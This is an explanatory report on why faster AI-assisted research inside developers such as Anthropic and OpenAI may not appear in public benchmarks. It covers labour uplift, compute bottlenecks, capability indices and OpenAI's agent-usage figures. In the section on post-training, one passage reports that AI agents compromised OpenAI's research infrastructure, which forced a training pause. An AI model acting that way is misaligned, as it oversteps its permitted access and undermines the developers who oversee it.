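# Why faster research inside AI developers may not show in products or public benchmarks

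## How research work becomes a released model and a public score

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use those models in their own research. The models write software, run experiments and help staff interpret the results. If this speeds up research, the resulting models should eventually improve faster too. People outside the companies have little evidence to check this against beyond the products the companies sell and the scores their released models earn on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

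The gap between internal and public evidence of faster progress can look very large. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The article also gives the eightfold figure relative to the code a typical engineer merged per day in 2024. The two comparisons can agree only loosely, because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and climbed during 2025. On either baseline, no public measure of how fast Claude models improve had risen by anything close to eightfold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the top score by any developer on its public capability index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

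Code per quarter is a rate, so it should be compared with how fast models improve, not how good they have become. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a person would need. Anthropic cites an eightfold rise on this measure in a year, from about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But task length was already doubling every seven months and now doubles roughly every four, so the rate of improvement has less than doubled. Anthropic also warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that its figure for code output is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

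### Labour, compute and capability

How much faster researchers work is a different quantity from how much faster models improve. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they now do with it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares an uplift of ten to a bubble in which a researcher lives ten days for every day outside. An uplift of ten is worth more than nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. *Research acceleration* is how many times faster a developer's models improve than in an earlier reference period, whatever the cause. A developer that buys more chips can have research acceleration without any labour uplift.

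Computing power, or compute, connects the two. Much of what researchers look for is *compute multipliers*, improved methods that give the same capability for less training compute. A method that halves the compute a model needs is a multiplier of two. Training compute multiplied by all the multipliers found so far gives *effective compute*, a common stand-in for overall capability. But nobody knows whether an idea is a multiplier until someone has tried it, and trying it takes *experiment compute*, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train the final model or serve customers.

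### One improvement, from idea to score

Suppose a researcher thinks of a better order for a model's training texts. The developer first has to decide to pursue the idea, and until it does, the public sees no sign of it. Anthropic says that work with highly capable models has produced far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

If the idea is taken up, a person or, more likely, a model writes the code. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The delay then moves to human code review, which Anthropic names as a new bottleneck. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding only halves the project's length. Outsiders see only the measurements of this stage that the company chooses to share,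 and the eightfold figure is one of them.

The researcher then trains two small models, one with the new ordering and one without, and compares them. Most such experiments stay private. Chips and time are the limits at this stage. AI researchers interviewed by the research organisation Forethought for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the running time of experiments to constrain progress even with abundant AI labour, though they also thought that AI could learn more from the same compute by designing better experiments.

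A good result at small scale then needs a larger and more expensive test, and many ideas can fail there. Anthropic published one such case. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much the supervision closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. It would still count as a success in an internal tally of experiments, even though customers would find no difference in the product.

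An idea that survives the larger test still has to get into a core training run, the long and expensive run that produces the next main model. If the run has already begun, the idea may have to wait for the next one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes getting into a core run as the goal of a process in which researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and integrate what works. Capabilities advance when all of these steps succeed together, and a failure at any one can hold up the rest. At this stage, outsiders may hear that a company is training a new model, but they seldom learn what is in it.

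Developers then use post-training to turn the raw model into a useful assistant or agent. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This training can stop for reasons unrelated to the quality of an idea. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Some other work stayed on hold, while part of it resumed under tighter controls. OpenAI described the effect on its training in September.

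Safety testing overlaps with these stages and continues after them. Some of it happens before the developer's own staff are allowed to use the model freely. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team checked its behaviour. Outsiders usually learn the results of safety testing from a system card, the long report a developer publishes alongside a model.

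The developer then uses the model for its own work, often before or without releasing it publicly. This is called *internal deployment*. The model can already help produce the next improvement at this stage, and the public may not know it exists. *Release lag* is the time between when a developer can use a model internally and when outsiders can use or test it. Anthropic's chart of code per engineer marks Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for its announcement.

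A developer may also decide not to release a model. Anthropic did not at first offer Mythos Preview to the public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all major software. In May the company released Claude Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's assessment (2026) did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. A customer who judged the company's progress by its newest general product would not have been looking at its best model.

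Outsiders run their benchmarks last, and by then the tests may be too easy. METR found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The new ordering of training texts is also combined with every other change in the model, so a public score cannot show what the ordering contributed or whether AI helped find it.

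### How many benchmarks become one number

A single benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%, so no one test can track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adapting item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI uses this approach in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks to give each model a single capability score.

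In an exam, a student's chance of solving a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. The ECI treats a whole benchmark much as an examiner treats a question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models close to its own level. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from whatever scores exist. It puts in no information about a model's date, maker or training compute.

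WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Now imagine one model that has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%, and another that has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%. They have no test in common, yet the formula places them at 140 and 150. The comparison works because other models took overlapping sets of benchmarks, which fixes how hard each benchmark is relative to the rest. (A real estimate needs more than one score: Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%.)

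The ECI scale has no natural zero, so a ratio such as "eight times the ECI" is meaningless. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty does not change the predicted scores, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Analysts can only compare slopes, the points gained per year in different periods, and look for a *trend break*, a date at which the slope changes.

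A single index score also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their statistical model predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. If a developer's research gains go mainly into coding, the index will rise less than the coding scores.

Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which the company's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes as an internal fork. It uses the same method with different data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that document, says the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both Anthropic's data and Epoch AI's, so scores on the two indexes are not comparable.

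The AECI can include models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. One of these, which the company's August 2026 risk report calls Model 2, was for internal use only. It scored 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the index, according to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. Because the index includes such models, outsiders cannot recompute it. Anthropic published the early scores only as points on a plot, so a statistical consultant had to read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The set of tests also changes. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and the consultant's follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, notes that the values for older models also shifted slightly.

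### Unreleased, absorbed or overstated

The mismatch between an eightfold increase in code and a much smaller change in public scores has three possible explanations. One is that the gain is real, but the better models have not been released, so outsiders cannot test them yet. A developer's internal scores should then be ahead of the public ones. If the release lag holds steady at four months, the public trend is the internal trend four months late, with the same slope, so a speed-up that began a year ago should already be visible. It could stay hidden longer only if the lag grew or some models were never released.

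The gain may also be real but *absorbed* before it improves a model's capabilities. Engineers may finish their code sooner and then wait for a reviewer or for chips, or they may use the time on work that no benchmark covers. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of API errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Customers may have noticed a steadier service, but the fixes would not have raised a model's score. If absorption is the main explanation, internal capability scores should accelerate little more than public ones, even if the amount of code and the number of experiments rise steeply.

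The reported gain may also be overstated. Counting lines of code does not distinguish useful code from padding, and people may overestimate their own speed-up, a bias that Anthropic acknowledges in its staff survey. Timing the same kind of work with and without AI would be the most direct test.

All of these can be true of one company at once. In an invented example, a developer produces eight times as much code, which reflects a labour uplift of three. Scarce experiment compute limits the result to models improving 1.7 times as fast, and the best of those models is six months from release. The code count then overstates the labour uplift, the compute shortage absorbs part of the real gain, and part of what remains is unreleased. Telling these effects apart requires evidence from inside a developer, and little of it is public. METR spent part of 2026 examining Anthropic with unusual access,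 and published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

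## Economic models: why a large gain in research labour yields a smaller gain in capability

The simplest model of how a gain in labour shrinks is Amdahl's law, the rule Anthropic cites for its code-review bottleneck. If a share p of a project's time goes s times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the project goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI speeds up 60 of them tenfold. Those 60 days shrink to 6 and the other 40 remain, so the project takes 46 days and goes about 2.2 times as fast. Making the AI ten times faster again would save only another five days. Even instant AI work would leave 40 days, a speed-up of 2.5.

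The limit rises if AI takes over more kinds of work. If it could also do half of the remaining 40 days' work at ten times the speed, the project would take 28 days and go 3.6 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research by separating improvements that give more AI labour per unit of compute from those that shrink the share of tasks only people can do. A developer whose AI gets faster without taking on new kinds of task may therefore see its overall gains level off until the AI learns to do another of the tasks left to people.

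Amdahl's law also assumes that a project needs a fixed mix of tasks. Researchers can change the mix when one kind of work gets faster, for example by coding five versions of an idea instead of debating which one to try. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allowed for this when he estimated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies about labour uplift. He used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power, its weight, and multiplies the results. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, labour uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law gives 1.8 with the same numbers.

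Kwa bases his argument for a flexible mix of coding and other work on the amount of code researchers produce. With a fixed mix, they could at most double their code output, because the other half of the job would soon fill all their time. So if code output rose eightfold, the mix must have changed. But some of the extra code may be padding. If AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, and AI helps less with important code than with trivial code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08, compared with his central estimate of about 2.5.

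### Cotra's chain from labour to capability

A two- or threefold increase in research labour still has to produce better models. In November 2026 Cotra worked backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and calculated how much AI would have to be speeding up researchers to cause this.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and compute multipliers. If training compute grows no faster than before, all of the extra growth has to come from multipliers. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, doubling the total growth rate would require multipliers to grow three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If multipliers had supplied two-thirds, they would need to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the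 speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Multipliers in turn come from labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights:

pace of finding multipliers = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old path, the labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up in finding multipliers, so finding them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because a developer that has been moving faster for several months has already used up more of the easy ideas, but she calls the figure very uncertain. It is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report, though agreement between a rough model and informal self-reports is weak support for either.

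Linch (2026) makes the same point in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, using the example of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Its physicists would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time even if they had thought twice as fast.

The chain also runs forwards. Let U be the labour uplift, a the weight on labour, and m the share of earlier progress that came from multipliers. If training and experiment compute grow as before, then

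research acceleration = (1 − m) + m × U^a

If the labour uplift is 3 and both a and m are one half, multipliers arrive √3, or about 1.73, times as fast. Training compute contributes as much as before, so overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.73, or about 1.37 times as fast. A year's worth of progress would still take about nine months, even with researchers getting three times as much done. Overall progress would be 1.73 times as fast only if multipliers had supplied all of the earlier progress.

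### How much depends on the weights

Cotra chose equal weights for simplicity, and other weights give quite different answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a weight of 0.55 on labour, treats anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible, and attributes two-thirds of progress to multipliers. With those central values, a labour uplift of 4 makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the rate of progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. The formula above gives the following results for weights from 0.3 to 0.7.

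| Weight on labour | Share of earlier progress from multipliers | Acceleration from a labour uplift of 3 | Labour uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | One half | 1.20 | 39 |
| 0.3 | Two-thirds | 1.26 | 21 |
| 0.5 | One half | 1.37 | 9 |
| 0.5 | Two-thirds | 1.49 | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | One half | 1.58 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | Two-thirds | 1.77 | 3.7 |

The acceleration varies much less than the uplift needed to double progress, which differs by a factor of ten between the top and bottom rows. Actual estimates of that uplift vary about as widely. According to Redwood Research, the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires an uplift of around 8. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that the uplift needed was roughly ten times what it was then seeing. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so this suggests about 40, close to the top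 row. Redwood Research was very sceptical that doubling progress would take so much. Anthropic had not published the model behind its estimate, so outsiders could not trace the difference to a particular assumption.

In Kwa's simplest model, eight times as much code gives a labour uplift of 2.8. Under Redwood Research's central weights, multipliers then arrive 1.77 times as fast, and overall progress is about 1.5 times as fast. With Kwa's central estimate of the uplift, 2.5, overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code may therefore produce only a fairly modest increase in how fast models improve, even if every extra line is useful.

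One way to estimate the weights is to look at spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to that input's weight. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, which would put the weight on labour near the bottom of Redwood Research's range. But this method fails if a developer cannot hire as many good researchers as it wants, because labour may then be worth much more than its share of the budget suggests.

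### When more researchers cannot make up for missing chips

A Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling, so it implies that a developer with enough labour could find multipliers at any speed on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection that progress needs compute-heavy experiments, so beyond some point extra labour might achieve nothing without more compute. One of the AI researchers Forethought interviewed said this was already happening, with a backlog of experiments.

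The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone adds nothing. A value of one gives the Cobb-Douglas function, and above one labour replaces compute more easily. The table below changes only σ, keeping equal weights and the even split between multipliers and training compute.

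| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Acceleration from a labour uplift of 3 | Acceleration from a labour uplift of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.45 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When σ is 0.5, the formula for multipliers becomes Amdahl's law, with experiment compute as the half of the project that AI cannot speed up. Even unlimited labour could then only double the pace of finding multipliers, so overall progress could be at most 1.5 times as fast. Leaving aside the extreme of fixed proportions, σ makes little difference at an uplift of 3, but at an uplift of 10 progress could almost triple or speed up by less than half, depending on σ.

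*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the highest estimate of σ in the table, 2.58. The estimate is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a company shifts towards compute as its relative price falls, the more easily compute must be able to replace labour, and the higher the estimate of σ.

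Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure of compute. Useful experiments may have to be close in size to the best current models, and those models grew so fast that each such experiment cost more even as chips became cheaper. When they counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, their estimate dropped to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the measure of compute, the same 27 yearly observations suggest either that labour replaces compute easily or that it cannot replace it at all.

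The data are too limited to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, and assumed it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. They warn that this could badly distort the estimate based on near-frontier experiments, because it makes the number of experiments constant by assumption. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may define research and training differently. Whitfill and Wu are also co-authors of the paper with Cunningham, and in it they call the earlier findings inconclusive.

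A developer can also respond to a compute bottleneck by buying more chips. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes each extra chip more valuable. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic would therefore have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion to its labour uplift. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the company's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. In the worked example, tripling both experiment compute and labour would triple the pace of finding multipliers and double overall progress, while tripling labour alone would multiply overall progress by 1.37.

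Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers all uses of compute, not just research, and compute was already growing fast in earlier years. Only growth in research compute beyond the earlier trend would help explain an acceleration.

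### Diminishing returns to research

The calculations so far compare speeds at a single moment. A gain in labour also yields less over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first and each further improvement of the same proportion takes more work. In a standard model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, steady progress therefore needs research effort that keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues take both research effort and algorithmic efficiency in AI to grow about threefold a year. Research effort here combines labour and experiment compute, and algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability.

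If AI doubles a developer's research effort once and then gives no further help, efficiency at first improves twice as fast, but the developer also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. If progress at any given level of efficiency is proportional to effort, the pace falls to 1.4 times the old pace after six months and 1.2 times after a year, and eventually returns to the old pace. The developer keeps a twofold lead in efficiency, equal to between seven and eight months of ordinary progress. On a chart of capability scores, this would look like a step up followed by the old slope, so analysts looking for a lasting change in slope could miss it.

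To sustain the doubled pace, research effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If hiring and chip purchases stay on their old paths, AI has to supply the extra factor of three each year. With equal weights on labour and compute, that would require the labour uplift to rise ninefold every year. By that arithmetic, Cotra's increase from a range of four to nine to about ten is a modest allowance for several months of faster progress.

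Returns can also diminish sooner in some kinds of research than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. Some of the easier work has limited room for improvement. If software uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect software can only double what the chip does. Progress could therefore speed up and then stall until AI starts to help with the harder work.

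The capabilities that improve may also be narrow. An AI system that gets better at optimising algorithms can speed up the next round of research without improving as much at the work customers want done. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while the broader capabilities that matter to the economy did not. Products and general benchmarks would then show little of the gain, even if the developer released every model immediately.

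### The productivity J-curve

A developer may also put some of its extra labour into preparing for later research, which delays the gain in capability. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a similar delay across whole economies in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When companies adopt a general-purpose technology such as computing, they have to redesign their processes, train their staff and write new software. National accounts include the cost of this work but omit much of what it creates, because companies build these assets for their own use. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low in the early years and too high later, when the investment pays off. Plotted over time, the gap between measured and true productivity is shaped like a J.

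The same could happen at an AI developer whose researchers get twice as much done with AI but spend 40% of their time building agent tools and test environments. Only 60% of the doubled effort goes into better models, so the effective labour uplift is 1.2. A year later, the new tools have made the researchers three times as productive as they were without AI, and upkeep takes 10% of their time, so the effective uplift is 2.7. In the worked example with equal weights and an even split, models improve 1.05 times as fast in the first year and 1.32 times as fast in the second. Outsiders would see almost no change at first and then a sudden acceleration, even though the researchers' productivity doubled in the first year and rose by only half in the second.

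The delay applies to AI developers better than the argument about measurement does. National statistics that leave out a company's new software miss something of value that already exists, but a benchmark that shows no gain while staff build tools is correct, because the model has not yet improved. The curve also depends on a change in how much work goes into preparation. If a developer always spent 40% of its time on tools, its progress would show neither the early dip nor the later catch-up.

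An AI developer's J-curve should also be short. Companies took decades to reorganise around computers, but agents can write many of the tools an AI developer needs, and a new model may make old tools unnecessary within months. Even in the slower case of computers, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that US productivity at the end of 2017 was only 15.9% above the official figure once they counted the hidden assets tied to computer hardware and software. The gap could be much larger for a single fast-growing company than for a national economy, but their result gives little reason to think that preparation alone could hide a severalfold gain for long.

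### Why the gain in capability could be larger

These models mostly assume that an experiment uses as much compute, and teaches researchers as much, as it did before AI. AI could change both by choosing which ideas to test, stopping failing runs early or finding ways to learn from smaller models. Whitfill and Wu represent the last of these with a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of the frontier scale were reliable, a developer could run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full scale. Whitfill and Wu keep the factor constant because they assume that AI extrapolates no better than people do. If AI doubled the factor, the effect would be the same as doubling experiment compute. In the worked example, multipliers would then arrive √6, or about 2.45, times as fast, and progress would be about 1.7 times as fast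 instead of 1.37.

Better models may also raise the labour uplift for the next round of research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without faster growth in staff or chips. In public data, models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each roughly 2.7-fold increase in training compute. Assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, they calculate that each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

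Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point actually raises uplift by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence for any uplift was still inconclusive, and Anthropic's staff survey suggested that uplift grew fourfold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. It is also a gain in labour alone, so if labour makes up half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, each point adds only about 4% to research effort. Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress, but it cannot keep progress accelerating by itself. The estimate is an average over a period in which AI went from almost no help to a great deal, so the latest figure could be higher.

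Studies of feedback often leave out the bottlenecks that matter most here. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) sets aside limits on compute and data for simplicity, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not cover shortages of experiment compute. Forethought included compute bottlenecks when it estimated how much full automation of AI research would initially speed up software progress. Its estimates ranged from 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8.

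Evidence from inside a developer could narrow such ranges, and some of it favours the larger gains. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. If so, the company may still be some way from the ceilings in these models, at least while it keeps adding compute. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate the weights. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since listed compute allocation as one of three things the company will report. Figures for how much compute goes to experiments, training and running AI researchers would replace one of the roughest assumptions in the calculations, though they would not show how well labour can substitute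 for compute.

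## Developers' own records: where the extra research work goes

OpenAI has published some of the internal figures needed for such calculations. On 6 September 2026, it reported how its research staff had used AI from January to mid-August, and a second report on 18 November extended the record to October. Together, the reports describe a steep rise in the use of agents and in the amount of code, but a much weaker recent rise in the number of experiments.

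### How much work agents do at OpenAI

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. It uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

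Use kept growing in the autumn. The table shows the earlier figures alongside those for October, as given in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time, in workdays per researcher workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
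| Tasks of two to four human hours that agents finish unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight human hours that agents finish unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |

Running time is a poor guide to how much useful work the agents do. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, totaled across every agent a researcher starts and every subagent those agents start. If an agent sends five subagents to look for the same bug for an hour, OpenAI's total rises by about six hours, but the researcher gets one bug fixed.

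Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much work researchers give AI. The median researcher's use, measured in dollars, rose about fourfold between mid-August and October, while average running time less than doubled. Part of the difference may be statistical, because a few heavy users can raise an average without moving the median. In August, a researcher at the 90th percentile already used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day. List prices also vary between models, so a researcher who switches to a more expensive model will appear to use more AI without giving it more work.

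One question in the November report comes closer to measuring labour uplift. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of the headcount. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the full team without them, each person gets about 1.67 times as much done. The labour uplift would be somewhat lower, because a team that loses 40% of its members usually loses less than 40% of its output. In the earlier worked example with equal weights and an even split, even an uplift of 1.67 would make overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

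### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also tried to measure whether agents finished what researchers asked them to do. For the September report, it sampled 2% of conversations from January to July and had an AI agent classify the outcomes. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose over the period, but researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

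OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This makes the success rates more reliable for the remaining tasks, but those tasks are probably not typical of research, because it is much easier to tell whether an agent repaired a data pipeline than whether it chose a promising idea.

A higher success rate can save far more time than it seems to promise. Suppose a researcher delegates three-hour tasks, spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking the result, and redoes every failed task from the beginning. At the March success rate of 23%, each task still takes the researcher about 2.8 hours on average, so delegation saves 11 minutes. At the October rate of 46%, it takes 2.1 hours and saves 53 minutes. The saving has grown almost fivefold, which may help to explain why researchers now delegate so much more. Yet the researcher gets through these tasks only about 1.4 times as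 fast as by hand. (The true gain could be larger, since a failed attempt may leave usable code behind.)

Better models may not account for the whole rise from 23% to 46%. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have learned what to delegate. But if researchers give better models harder work, the success rate will understate the models' improvement.

How much agents help depends heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A developer with such agents can watch many more runs than before, but its engineers remain just as busy with the difficult code. The difficult code is therefore another example of the bottleneck in Amdahl's law, which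 an average success rate hides.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the developers' records with forecasts based on benchmarks. In Naam's reconstruction from public capability scores, the best models on 1 September should have completed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam's central estimates for real research tasks are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the forecast is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam also matches the models being compared, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

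OpenAI's October success rates fit the low estimate fairly well. They drop only from 46% to 35% when tasks become twice as long, so tasks must be far shorter for the rate to reach 80%. A standard S-shaped curve through those two points reaches 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes.

But 80% is a harsh standard for real requests, because a researcher may ask for something that cannot be done, whereas benchmark designers usually know that a task has a solution. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The twelve-minute figure is therefore probably too low an estimate of what the agents can do. The gap is still a reason not to infer a large gain in research from benchmark scores alone, since models can improve faster on clean test problems than on the work researchers need done.

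### More code, but few more experiments

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose as researchers adopted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI cautioned that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

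The record since then looks less impressive. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads the November charts as showing that experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, although the use of coding tools had risen roughly tenfold since July and lines of code per contributor had followed the same trend. A naive reading of those increases would suggest that researchers were eight times as productive.

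The number of experiments per researcher equals the experiment compute available per researcher divided by the average compute per experiment. If compute per researcher doubles and the number of experiments per researcher stays the same, the average experiment must be using twice as much compute, unless some chips are idle. An unchanged count may therefore mean that researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on. It may also mean that they have moved to larger, more informative tests, or that agents now help them discard weak ideas before running anything. Only in the first case would a shortage of compute be offsetting the gain in labour.

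Grendel1209 argues that the November report should lower confidence in METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and the same kind of help should have produced an obvious gain at OpenAI too. The comparison is reasonable, but the number of experiments is too indirect a measure to support the argument strongly. Anthropic's researchers could learn more from each experiment, or have more compute for each, and a chart of OpenAI's experiments would not show either difference.

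Outsiders can check at least one part of the record for code, because OpenAI develops Codex in a public repository. Epoch AI analysed the changes that individual contributors made to it. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each change. By these estimates, individual contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing fraction of the days when they merged code.

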